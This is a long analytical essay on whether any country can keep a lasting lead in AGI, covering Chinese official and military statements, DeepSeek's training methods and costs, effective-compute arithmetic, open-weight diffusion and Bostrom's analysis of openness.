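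The article has some standing because Hu has held the rank of major general and was the chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system, and because editors at *PLA Daily* review what they publish for agreement with party and military positions. However, it appeared in a forum column and is not doctrine. Its English translator found no visible follow-up. PLA writing in 2025 and 2026 turned instead to practical subjects, such as deploying DeepSeek's models.

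A broader survey suggests that Rong and Hu's article was unusual. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organization RAND, examined more than 100 articles that PLA-affiliated publications printed between January 2024 and July 2025. Many dealt with using AI to speed up the kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to destroying it. The researchers found little discussion of uncontrolled AI or the risk of escalation, which Rong and Hu covered at some length.

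Several of these writers want a lead. In 2025 Fu Wanjuan, a professor at the National University of Defense Technology, described the PLA's strategy as an attempt to create "a new generational gap with the armed forces of developed countries". That aim would make little sense if rivals could always close the gap within months, or if it had no military value while it lasted. In April 2026 a *PLA Daily* commentary on the American and Israeli campaign against Iran called AI a "core engine" that was reshaping warfare. According to Liu's *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military*, the commentary urged the PLA to adopt AI quickly to gain the advantage in future wars.

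This ambition is older than DeepSeek. Bassler and Noon (2021), in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, found Chinese military theorists describing AI as a rare opportunity for "leapfrog development", in which a new technology reduces the value of what the leading power has already built, so a country that has been behind can overtake it. Leapfrogging assumes that America's lead is temporary, but also that the country that jumps ahead gains something worth having. It therefore doesn't support step 5, the claim that nobody can turn a short lead into lasting dominance.

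Chinese military authors disagree mainly about whether AI makes war more or less likely, which one can answer without deciding whether the leader in AI would dominate everyone else. Morris and Gao (2025), in *PLA Watch #1*, compared Rong and Hu with other PLA-affiliated researchers who thought that AI could make deterrence more stable by helping each side perceive the other's signals and decide faster. Even these more optimistic researchers acknowledged that AI weapons could favor preemptive action in a crisis.

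The closest thing to an argument for step 6 in this literature is an article on the history of American nuclear strategy by Ge Hanwen of the National University of Defense Technology, which Morris and Gao also summarized. Ge discussed the period when the United States had a "nuclear monopoly" and was willing to consider using it. He found that nuclear weapons became a tool of deterrence rather than coercion, and that nuclear threats mostly failed to deter regional conflicts. One could argue from this that sole possession of a terrible weapon brings much less power than people expect.

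Ge was not writing about AI, however, and he did not conclude that being behind is safe. In his view, real stability comes only from mutually assured destruction, and American pressure pushes China to strengthen its nuclear forces so that it can retaliate. His reasoning applies to AGI only if a country with AGI could not disable its rival's means of retaliation, which is one of the main points in dispute.

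### How much of this is explicit

The table sorts the main texts by the three claims.

| Text | AI should not belong to one country or a few | Nobody can hold a lead | Being first to AGI would not be decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li Qiang, July 2025 (TechCentral) | Yes | No, he warns of an "exclusive game" | Not discussed |
| Action plan, July 2025 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs) | Implied by its call for open access | Not discussed | Not discussed |
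| Xi, July 2026 | Yes | Not discussed | Not discussed |
| Wang Yi, March 2025 (Sina Finance) | Yes | Blockades will fail, but he gives no time | Not discussed |
| South China Morning Post, July 2026 | Yes, following Xi | Only that Chinese open models will spread | Not discussed |
| Di, September 2025 | No, he wants China to win the market | American companies cannot, but China might | Doubts that AGI will arrive |
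| Rong and Hu, January 2025 | Not discussed | AGI will spread | Leans the other way |
| Fu Wanjuan, 2025 (Wang and colleagues) | Not discussed | No, the PLA aims to open a gap | Not discussed |

Chinese officials have often made the moral demand explicitly, and Wang Yi explicitly made the prediction. None of the people in the table states step 6, so the last column contains no "yes".

The opposite view, that China is racing to AGI because it expects the winner to dominate, also relies heavily on inference. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argued in October 2025 that AGI had gone from an implicit to an explicit goal of Chinese policy since 2017. Most Western specialists disagree, according to Rong and Hu's translator. The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found little evidence of a Chinese AGI program directed from the top, and Kyle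 Chan of RAND reached a similar conclusion in February 2026. China's main AI plan, from August 2025, sets targets for adoption (70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030) rather than for reaching the frontier.

Part of the dispute is about translation. The Chinese term 通用人工智能 can mean either artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI. The translator thought much of the Jamestown evidence fitted the second meaning better. Rong and Hu avoided the ambiguity by giving the Chinese term once and using the English letters *AGI* for the rest of the article.

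The term "first-mover advantage" also comes from foreign analysts. Ahmad (2025), in *Seizing First Mover Advantage*, wrote that AI and other new technologies had compelled the PLA to capitalize on a first-mover advantage. That may be a fair interpretation of "leapfrog development" and "generational gap", but it is an outsider's, and it concerns military AI in general rather than AGI.

Some Chinese founders say they want AGI. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of the AI company Zhipu, has said the company exists to explore what AGI ultimately is, and Liang has said DeepSeek's destination is AGI. Neither remark implies that China has to reach AGI before the United States.

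Even if the skeptics are right that Beijing is not racing to AGI, we cannot tell what its leaders think AGI would do. They may think it is out of reach, as Di does, or too expensive with the chips they have, or they may think it would not be decisive. These views would all lead to much the same policy documents, but only the last would mean that the leaders support step 6.

Outsiders also see only part of the record. Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that he had no view into China's defense sector, and Wang and colleagues warned that academic articles may not reflect what the PLA does. Since March 2025, Chinese rules have further restricted what people can post online about the military, and Morris and Gao expected this to cut off some useful sources.

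### Motives

Chinese officials would have reasons to say most of this whether or not it was true. They want Washington to lift its chip controls, and it is convenient for them to argue that the controls backfire. Wang Yi's answer was also good for morale at home, since he compared Chinese technology to Nezha, a hero of Chinese mythology, soaring into the heavens through the storm.

Xi's promises may also serve a diplomatic purpose. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, thought the popularity of Chinese open models gave Beijing a rare chance to make other countries dependent on its technology. She saw the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China has set up in Shanghai, as a way to bring developing countries over to Chinese AI. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, said Xi's promises were meant for countries without frontier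 labs of their own, which is most of the world, rather than for Washington. Di's essay describes this kind of strategy, but it is his own proposal and does not show that Xi had the same reasons.

These motives lower the value of the statements as testimony. We should not believe that chip controls are failing just because the foreign minister of the country they target says so. But the motives do not make the prediction false, and other people can check how quickly Chinese labs catch up. (Amodei, as a competitor of DeepSeek, has interests too.)

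The natural worry about the moral demand is that China would drop it after taking the lead. There are a few signs of this. Arcesati mentioned media reports that Beijing might restrict access to Chinese open models, but could not tell whether the reason was safety or fear of leaking know-how. Schaefer noted that rising training costs made closed models more tempting for Chinese companies, although she took Xi's speech as a sign that the government was not ready to give up on open source. If China did close its models, it would be inconsistent, but countries without their own AI labs would still have the same reasons to object to a monopoly.

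In the speech in which he warned of an "exclusive game", Li Qiang also acknowledged that a shortage of semiconductors was a major bottleneck, much as Liang did to his investors. DeepSeek's efficiency had supposedly made semiconductors less important. These admissions deserve more weight because they went against both men's interest in making their audiences confident in Chinese AI.

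## Whether efficient training cancels an advantage in compute

If efficient training helps labs with many chips as much as labs with few, then step 1 of the argument can be true, that a lab with little compute can come near the frontier, and the labs with the most compute can still stay ahead. Li Qiang's and Liang's worries about chips are surprising only if efficient training mainly helps labs with few chips.

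### How DeepSeek saved compute

DeepSeek made most of its savings in V3, the general model it used to build R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes them in detail.

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that most of its parameters belong to small sub-networks called experts. A router scores the experts against each token and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. V3 therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on any one token, while an ordinary, "dense" model uses all of its parameters on every token. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so training V3 took about as much compute per token as training a dense model with 37 billion parameters.

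The difference between 37 and 671 billion parameters overstates how much compute DeepSeek saved, because a much smaller dense model could probably match V3. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) cites a fairer comparison, in which an earlier DeepSeek mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion total parameters used about 40% of the compute to match a 7-billion-parameter dense model from Meta.

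Routers tend to favor a few experts, which overloads them and leaves the chips that hold the others idle. The usual remedy is to penalize imbalance during training, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead added an adjustable bonus to each expert's score. After every training step, it lowered the bonus of overloaded experts and raised that of underused ones. The bonus affects which experts a token goes to, but not how much each chosen expert's output counts.

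Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek carried over from V2, saves memory by compressing what the model stores about earlier text. A language model has to refer back to that text as it writes, so the standard design stores a large set of numbers for every earlier token. DeepSeek's design stores one short list for each token, plus a small piece that encodes its position, and reconstructs the rest when needed. This mostly makes the finished model cheaper to run. It presumably made R1 cheaper to train as well, since that training consisted largely of generating very long answers.

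DeepSeek also did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. But 8 bits cover only a small range of values, so if one number in a large group is far bigger than the others, scaling the group to fit can round the small numbers to nearly zero. DeepSeek therefore scaled the numbers in smaller groups, some of 128 numbers and others in blocks of 128 by 128. The chips also lost precision when adding up many 8-bit products, with errors of nearly 2% in one preliminary test, so DeepSeek moved the running totals to more precise circuits at short intervals. It kept the most sensitive parts of the model, such as the router, at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of what 16-bit arithmetic gave.

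The remaining large saving was in communication. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, GPUs that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip industry, noted that an H800 computes as fast as Nvidia's H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. This especially slows a mixture-of-experts model, whose experts sit on many machines, and V3's chips would have spent about as much time communicating as computing. DeepSeek arranged the work so that the chips did both at the same time, and it never sent a token to more than four machines.

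DeepSeek trained R1 by comparing answers within a group, which needs no second model to predict scores. *DeepSeek-R1* includes a test on a small model of this method against the older one, which does need a second model. The older method did considerably worse with its usual settings but nearly as well after careful tuning. So the group method also saves tuning effort, but it doesn't necessarily produce a better model.

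### The $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, which took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or 180,000 per trillion tokens. Teaching the model to handle longer documents took another 119,000 GPU-hours and the final adjustments took 5,000, for a total of 2.788 million. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, which gives $5.576 million.

Many people doubted the figure when it became famous, but it is plausible for what it measures. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, checked it against the size of the model and of the training data:

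$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

For a model with this design, Epoch AI judged DeepSeek's numbers to be "if anything high".

The figure covers only the official training run. The report says it excludes earlier research and trial runs on the design, the algorithms and the data. That work would include any failed attempts, although DeepSeek reported no serious failures in the final run. The figure also omits salaries, and it counts hardware only as rent for the roughly two months of the run, whereas a lab that owns its chips has to pay for them in full. V3 also learned some of its reasoning from a model in the R1 series, and the 5,000 GPU-hours of final adjustments can't include training that model.

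In September 2025, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. CTV News reported that it contained DeepSeek's first estimate of what R1 had cost. The paper's cost table lists 101,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating training examples and 41,000 for R1 itself. At $2 per GPU-hour, the total of 147,000 comes to $294,000.

The $294,000 is the cost of turning V3 into R1. Adding the $5.6 million for V3 brings the total to about $5.9 million. The table leaves out DeepSeek's earlier experiments on a smaller model, which used older A100 chips. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*, outside estimates for V3 alone range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. These estimates evidently do not all count the same things.

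SemiAnalysis estimated DeepSeek's spending as a company, putting the total cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. A version of its commentary that OODA Loop reproduced puts the servers at about $1.3 billion, including more than $500 million for GPUs. SemiAnalysis believed that DeepSeek had access to around 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and that it shared its chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund Liang also founded, which used some of them for trading. These numbers come from SemiAnalysis's own model of the market, which outsiders cannot easily check, and nobody knows how to divide them between DeepSeek and High-Flyer.

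Still, they give a sense of proportion. Twenty thousand GPUs can supply about 175 million GPU-hours a year, and the V3 run took less than 2% of that. Epoch AI found that OpenAI and two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Zhipu (now also known as Z.ai), also use most of their research compute for experiments, generating training data and basic research rather than final training runs. Salaries would raise the total, but probably by less than compute does. At Anthropic, MiniMax and Zhipu, compute costs more than everything else combined, according to Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%*.

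Repeating the training of V3 and R1 might cost about $6 million for a developer that already knew exactly what to do and could rent the chips. The larger estimates are closer to what DeepSeek spent learning how to do it. Many comparisons in January 2025 set DeepSeek's cost for one run against its rivals' total spending.

This makes DeepSeek a weaker example for step 1 than it first appears. If SemiAnalysis was even roughly right, DeepSeek was a well-equipped lab, though it had far fewer chips than its richest competitors. It showed that such a lab can come close to the frontier, but it did not show that a poorly equipped lab can do the same.

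### Who gains when training becomes cheaper

Some Western researchers had drawn the strong conclusion before R1 existed. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, examined Hunyuan-Large, an open model that the Chinese company Tencent had trained on H20s, weaker Nvidia chips that American rules allowed it to buy. They argued that efficiency gains "have eroded the moat" that the United States built with its export controls.

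Their evidence supports a more modest claim. They compared Hunyuan-Large with other open models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek's own V2, not with the best closed ones. They also showed that Tencent used a 16-bit number format introduced by Google, Microsoft's software for splitting the model across chips, and Nvidia's software for communication between those chips. American labs could use the same tools on better chips.

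Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why this matters. They describe a model's performance $p$ as a function of the money $i$ that a lab invests in training compute:

$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

Here $f_h$ converts money into operations and improves as hardware gets cheaper, while $f_a$ converts operations into performance and improves as algorithms get better. An improvement in either has two effects. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less, so more labs can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given investment buys a better model, including for the biggest investors.

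Suppose a follower trains with $10^{24}$ FLOP and the leader with $2 \times 10^{25}$, twenty times as much. Both labs then adopt a newly published method that makes training ten times as efficient. The follower can now do what would previously have taken $10^{25}$ FLOP, half of what the leader used before. But the leader can now do what would have taken $2 \times 10^{26}$, so it still has twenty times the follower's effective compute.

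The leader has made progress since its last model, so a reporter who compares that model with the follower's new one will be right that the two are close but will understate the leader's current advantage.

More generally, if the follower's efficiency rises by a factor $g_F$ and the leader's by $g_L$, the ratio of their effective compute is

$$\frac{E_L}{E_F} = \frac{g_L}{g_F} \times \frac{C_L}{C_F}$$

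where $C_L$ and $C_F$ are the amounts of compute they actually use. Efficiency cancels the leader's advantage only to the extent that $g_F$ is larger than $g_L$. If only the follower had the tenfold improvement in the example, the ratio would fall to 2, and if only the leader had it, the ratio would rise to 200.

Most of DeepSeek's methods were available to other labs because DeepSeek published them. Gibney (2025), in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, reported that other researchers were already applying R1's training method to existing models. V3's 8-bit arithmetic is another example. According to the technical report, its method of scaling numbers in small groups is much like one Nvidia had announced for Blackwell, the company's next generation of GPUs. DeepSeek's engineers had to build it in software, but a lab that could buy the new chips would get something similar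 in hardware.

The work on communication is different because DeepSeek needed it partly to make up for the H800's slow data exchange, so a lab with unrestricted chips had less to gain from copying it. This work raised $g_F$ by more than $g_L$, but at best it could remove the H800's handicap and put DeepSeek where it would have been with the same number of H100s.

Pilz and colleagues also describe how the largest investors could gain a temporary monopoly, which challenges the claim that monopoly is impossible. A model's measured performance usually improves smoothly, but a useful ability may appear rather suddenly once performance passes some threshold. When better methods first bring a new ability within reach, the largest investors may be the only ones with enough compute to get it. They will then have little competition, or even "a full monopoly", until the methods improve further. The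 access effect eventually ends that monopoly, but by then the leader may have reached the next threshold.

### When the ratio does not hold

Pilz and colleagues assume in their basic model that every lab has equal access to improvements. They drop that assumption later in the paper because the leading labs had largely stopped publishing theirs. OpenAI, for example, described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but gave almost no such information about GPT-4 in 2023. Unpublished improvements from the leading labs spread when they leak, when employees change jobs, or when someone else makes the same discovery.

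Secrecy favors the leader, because a lab that publishes nothing can combine its own efficiency gains with those its rivals publish. Epoch AI similarly argued that labs with little compute can copy those with a lot, but that the reverse is equally possible, especially when the smaller lab's models are open. Liang's openness may help DeepSeek's reputation and recruitment, as he argued, but it doesn't help China gain on the United States in effective compute.

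A follower may also start with worse methods. Liang estimated in 2024 that Chinese labs needed four times as much compute for the same result, which would make them a quarter as efficient as the leaders. At that efficiency, a twentyfold difference in compute would become an eightyfold difference in effective compute. V3 may have removed much of this disadvantage for DeepSeek, but a lab can make that gain only once.

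A follower has the best chance of catching up if extra compute stops being useful. Pilz and colleagues give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s. A leader at such a ceiling gains nothing from better methods, while the access effect still helps others reach it. If AI in general had a ceiling like this, efficient training would cancel an advantage in compute.

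Ordinary diminishing returns help the follower much less than a ceiling does. Suppose, for illustration, that the avoidable part of a model's error is proportional to $E^{-0.05}$, where $E$ is effective compute. If the leader has twenty times the follower's effective compute, its avoidable error is about 14% lower. An efficiency gain that multiplies both labs' effective compute by ten reduces both errors by 11%, so the leader's is still 14% lower. The absolute difference also shrinks by 11%, but halving it would take a shared gain of about a millionfold.

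On this curve the leader's advantage lasts but is small, since twenty times the compute reduces error by only 14%. Whether that reduction matters depends on what a slightly better model can do that a slightly worse one can't. Pilz and colleagues note that a small edge can be very valuable where people compete directly, as in high-speed trading. It may have almost no value in a voice-controlled device that only has to recognize a few commands.

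A model's ability can keep improving after its test scores approach the maximum. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, R1 scored 97.3% and o1 scored 96.4%, so neither could lead by much. On SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge with far more room for improvement, R1 scored 30.1% and o1 scored 47.0%. People who took R1 as proof that extra compute no longer helped mostly cited results in mathematics and programming.

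The ratio may also change because some methods work only at large scale. Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago call these methods compute-dependent, and call methods that give about the same benefit at any scale compute-independent. They measured the benefit as compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute a baseline model needs to reach a given level of performance divided by the compute the improved model needs. A gain of 2 means the new method halves the compute needed, and a gain below 1 means it makes training less efficient.

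They first estimated gains from published results. The two methods they classified as compute-dependent were the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, with a gain of 20 to 50, and mixture-of-experts, with a gain of 7 to 11. The compute-independent methods on their list had gains of less than 2. If these estimates are right, the most valuable ideas have been those that need a lot of compute to be useful.

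They then trained small language models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters, adding one method at a time to a baseline.

| Method | Type | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization (keeps signals inside the model at a steady scale) | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings (encode word order) | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
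| FlashAttention (makes better use of the chip's memory) | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (stores less about earlier text) | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (looks at only some of the earlier text) | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and colleagues concluded that chip restrictions may slow progress but cannot stop it, because a lab with little compute can still improve its methods. The top half of the table supports this conclusion.

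The results don't fit the two categories neatly. By definition, compute-independent methods should give similar gains at both sizes, but the combined gain from these methods fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. If it kept falling, these methods would favor the smaller lab, since $g_F$ would be larger than $g_L$. The compute-dependent methods improved with size, as predicted, but approached break-even without reaching it.

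Both models were also tiny by current standards, and the researchers stopped training long before the models had learned all they could. The researchers did not test mixture-of-experts, the method that matters most for DeepSeek. These are useful first measurements, but they cannot show how a method would behave in a model thousands of times larger.

Even if many methods are compute-dependent, this may not hold DeepSeek back much. Sanderson and colleagues thought mixture-of-experts helps most in training runs above about $10^{23}$ FLOP, and training V3 took about thirty times that. The need for scale is a bigger obstacle for university departments than for DeepSeek. The leading labs might know of methods that work only with far more compute than DeepSeek has, but if so, they have not published them.

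### How fast efficiency grows

The speed of these improvements determines how long a follower takes to reach the leader's old level. If both labs keep their compute constant, the leader has $R$ times as much, and shared efficiency grows by a factor $g$ every year, the lag in years is

$$T = \frac{\ln R}{\ln g}$$

Estimates of $g$ vary a lot. The table converts several of them into yearly rates and shows the lag each implies if the leader has twenty times the follower's compute or budget. All but the last come from figures that Pilz and colleagues collected.

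| Estimate | Period | Gain per year | Lag if $R = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute to match AlexNet, an early image classifier | 2012–2019 | 1.7 times | 5.6 years |
| Compute to classify images with 93% accuracy | 2012–2022 | 2.5 times | 3.2 years |
| Price of training a model as good as GPT-3, as the company Mosaic claimed | 2020–2022 | 3.2 times | 2.6 years |
| Price of classifying images with 93% accuracy | 2017–2021 | 3.8 times | 2.3 years |
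| Amodei's guess for language models, in his essay on DeepSeek | Early 2025 | About 4 times | 2.2 years |

The two price estimates include cheaper hardware as well as better algorithms. The performance per dollar of GPUs for machine learning doubled about every two years, a factor of about 1.4 a year. Without the hardware gains, both estimates fall to between 2 and 3 times a year, close to the rate in the second row. So the measured rates agree better than they seem to, but they mostly concern image classifiers and stop in 2022. The only figure as recent as R1 is a guess by the head of a competing lab.

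The gap in training compute between DeepSeek's V3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 shows how much a lab could save by adopting the best methods available, not how fast those methods were improving. Sanderson and colleagues note that Meta needed 30.84 million GPU-hours, on better chips, to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, which was about as good as V3 or worse. That is eleven times V3's total, and Meta had released its model only five months earlier, so the gap seems to imply a much faster rate of improvement. But the two labs made different choices, and Meta had built a very large dense model when mixture-of-experts was already well known.

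Faster progress shortens the lag without changing the ratio of effective compute. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, the follower in the example would be only 1.3 years behind, but the leader would still have twenty times its effective compute, and each month of the lag would contain far more progress. The lead would therefore shrink when measured in months but not when measured in effective compute. Step 4 of the argument, that any lead is narrow and temporary, measures the lead in months. Effective compute may matter more for step 5, which concerns what the leader can do with its advantage.

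The formula also suggests that shared efficiency gains alone are too slow to support step 3, the claim that followers catch up within months. If efficiency improves fourfold each year, the lag is six months only when the leader has twice the follower's compute. A follower with a twentieth of the leader's compute would need other help to catch up that quickly, such as rapid growth in its own supply of chips or the chance to learn directly from the leader's models. The leader can also lengthen the lag by spending more on compute, which increases $R$. Pilz and colleagues note that GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020 and that GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later.

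R1 nevertheless followed o1 within months, perhaps partly because the training that turned V3 into R1 was new and still took little compute. According to DeepSeek's cost table, it took 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of what V3 itself had taken, so a shortage of chips was hardly an obstacle at that stage. A shortage would become one if the leading labs found that using a hundred times as much compute for the same kind of training made their models much better.

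## What open weights share and what they leave out

The second step of the argument is that open weights spread what a lab has built to everyone else. Anyone who downloads a model gets the result of a training run that may have cost millions of dollars, and can keep it. But the download leaves out much of what the lab needs to build its next model, and few recipients own enough hardware to run a large model for many users at once.

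### What a release contains

A release usually consists of the parameters, enough code to run them, a license and a technical report. Some licenses are more restrictive than the MIT License that DeepSeek chose for R1. Shivam (2026) points out in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that open weights do not necessarily come with unrestricted rights to modify and redistribute a model, or with its training data.

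DeepSeek did not publish the full training data for V3 and R1 or the full code that trained them. Recipients can still fine-tune the models by training them a little further on examples of their own, but they cannot repeat the original training or check directly what the models learned from.

Labs also keep most of their failed experiments private. Anyone else who wants to improve on R1 therefore has to use compute to rediscover which ideas don't work, while DeepSeek is already working on a successor.

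Chinese regulators have proposed controlling the export of large models' core technology. According to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, their list of that technology includes the weights, key checkpoints (copies saved partway through training), source code, architecture design, and methods for training the model and running it faster. A lab that publishes weights and a good paper gives away the first item and parts of the others.

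### Why publication is hard to reverse

If DeepSeek deleted R1 from its own page, copies would remain on other people's computers. DeepSeek could release later models under a stricter license, but people who already had R1 would keep the rights they received with it. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reported that the proposed controls would not cover technology already in the public domain through open-source releases or academic papers.

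A closed model is much easier to withdraw than an open-weight one. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign parties from using two AI models, according to a trade bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce authorities. By 6 July the department had withdrawn an export-control order on Anthropic's core models, according to a later issue. A government can issue and cancel such orders within weeks because the company runs the model on its own servers and can refuse customers.

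The permanence of open weights also has drawbacks. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, a November 2026 Bloomberg report by Ding and Anderson, cited researchers at the security company CrowdStrike who said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organizations in 14 countries. The hackers don't need accounts to use open weights, so DeepSeek cannot stop them by closing accounts.

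### Who can run the model

At 8 bits per parameter, V3's 671 billion parameters take up 671 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights takes nine of them, and holding the text the model is working on takes more. A model with 2 trillion parameters would need 25 for its weights. Storing each parameter in 4 bits halves the memory needed for the weights, and Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* notes that Moonshot has trained a model to run in such a format. A well-funded university or a medium-sized company can afford this hardware.

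Running many copies is a different matter. Suppose an organization has $S$ servers, each of which can generate $q$ tokens per second in total, and each AI agent needs $r$ tokens per second. The number of agents it can run at once is

$$n = \frac{S \times q}{r}$$

If, for example, a server generates 15,000 tokens per second and an agent needs 50, one server can support 300 agents. A university with three servers could run 900 agents, and a company with 10,000 servers could run 3 million. Both have the same weights, so their agents are equally capable, but the company can run more than 3,000 times as many.

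Better software does not change this ratio if everyone can use it. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) mentions vLLM, an open program for running language models that generates two to four times as much text on the same hardware. vLLM raises $q$ for both the university and the company. This is the performance effect, applied to running models rather than training them.

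The number of agents matters little for some purposes. A hospital summarizing its own records needs only enough capacity for its own staff. But the number of agents could matter a great deal in searching for flaws in an enemy's software or running research experiments, where more agents can try more things.

### Bostrom's theory of openness

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a 2017 paper by Nick Bostrom, examines how openness would affect a race to develop advanced AI. A developer may be ahead because it has better algorithms, better code, more data or more compute. Bostrom argues that if everyone shares algorithms and code, the main differences left are data and compute, so more developers will be close to the state of the art and the last stage of the race will be tighter.

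So far this supports the Chinese argument. Bostrom agreed that a tighter race makes it less likely that one developer becomes powerful enough to monopolize the benefits of advanced AI, and he found that attractive.

Bostrom was more worried about how openness would affect safety. Suppose a leading developer has a working system but needs another six months to build and test a way of controlling it. With a long lead, it can take the six months. In a tight race, it may lose its place to a less careful developer, and the more competitors there are, the more likely it is that one will go ahead without safeguards. The same applies if a safe system runs much more slowly than an unsafe one. Bostrom tentatively concluded that openness about science and code could raise the risk of catastrophe, even though it makes a monopoly less likely.

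Bostrom's version of openness differs somewhat from open weights. He meant the prompt publication of source code, algorithms and ideas, much of which DeepSeek and its peers hold back. But a lab that publishes weights shares the result of compute it has already used, which his definition does not cover. Someone who downloads R1 benefits from DeepSeek's 2.8 million GPU-hours without owning a GPU cluster. They get no compute for the next training run, however, so Bostrom's point about compute still applies to that run.

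It may even apply more strongly. Bostrom reasoned that when algorithms are public, influence over the outcome will depend more on computing power, which is easier to buy with existing wealth and easier for governments to control. If chips are the bottleneck, openness shifts influence toward whoever has them. That is awkward for China, whose best-known AI founder says its main problem is a shortage of chips.

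Bostrom also described a case in which openness makes a small group *more* likely to gain control of the future. In it, hardware is plentiful and a single missing idea would set off very rapid improvement in AI. If developers keep everything secret, each must make all the discoveries itself, which gives large groups a more than proportional advantage. Sharing everything except the last idea reduces that advantage, because each group's chance of success is then roughly proportional to its size.

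Some invented numbers show how large the difference could be. Let the chance that group $i$ wins be

$$P_i = \frac{n_i^{a}}{\sum_j n_j^{a}}$$

where $n_i$ is its number of researchers. One laboratory has 100 researchers and ten others have 10 each. With secrecy, let $a = 2$. The large laboratory wins with a probability of 91%. With openness, $a = 1$ and its chance falls to 50%, so it is now as likely as not that one of the ten small groups wins. Openness has kept all the groups close together, but one of them still wins. A narrow lead at the moment of the last discovery does not guarantee that nobody dominates afterward.

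Timing also limits the effect of openness. Bostrom pointed out that if advanced AI is still far off, most of what labs publish now would have spread anyway by the time of the final race. Today's openness would then do little to make that race closer. The effect would depend on whether labs still publish near the end, and he noted that a policy of openness "cannot serve as a credible commitment" to share if the lab can reverse it.

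### How far Chinese models have spread

Chinese open models are widely used. Brookings reported in 2026 that they had overtaken American models in cumulative downloads on sites such as Hugging Face. Earlier in the year, developers had also begun uploading more derivatives (modified versions of published models) based on Chinese models than on American ones. Alibaba's Qwen had replaced Meta's Llama as the most popular model family. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said that the company's customer-service agent relied heavily on Qwen.

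Downloads are a rough measure of influence. A developer may download the same model many times, or download it once and never use it, and the count leaves out customers who use the model through a cloud service. A derivative model is somewhat better evidence, since someone had to do some work to make it.

Jin and colleagues also counted forks on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A fork is a copy of a project made in order to modify it. Around major American policy events, including new export controls, weekly forks rose by 0.143 per project, or one extra fork every seven weeks, for language-model projects associated with China. They rose by 0.012 per project for those associated with the United States. The Chinese increase fits the idea that export controls made open models more attractive to Chinese developers, but the timing alone cannot show that the controls caused it.

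In scientific papers, Chinese and American researchers used Chinese open models at broadly similar rates. American patents, however, often mentioned ChatGPT, Claude and Llama but hardly ever Qwen or DeepSeek. Jin and colleagues suspected that companies' lawyers preferred not to mention Chinese models, and that patents therefore understate how much American businesses use them. This is plausible, since researchers at American companies discuss these models in their papers. American companies may also just be slower to build Chinese models into products they want to protect.

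The models have become part of other countries' national projects too. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* gives the example of Rakuten AI 3.0, which Rakuten launched in March 2026 as Japan's largest model, with some government funding. Its configuration files revealed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3. The Japanese lab Abeja used Qwen to build another government-funded model, and Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, also uses Qwen as its base.

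People's Liberation Army (PLA) writers have discussed how to deploy DeepSeek's models, and the army can run them on its own closed networks without the company's help or permission. Because the models can be downloaded for free, some of this use could be absent from procurement records. Other armies can download the same files, so open weights give the PLA no exclusive advantage, although an army with more chips can do more with them.

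This is good evidence that Chinese labs have shared a useful capability very widely, but it does not show whether they have shared the best one that exists.

### What stays closed

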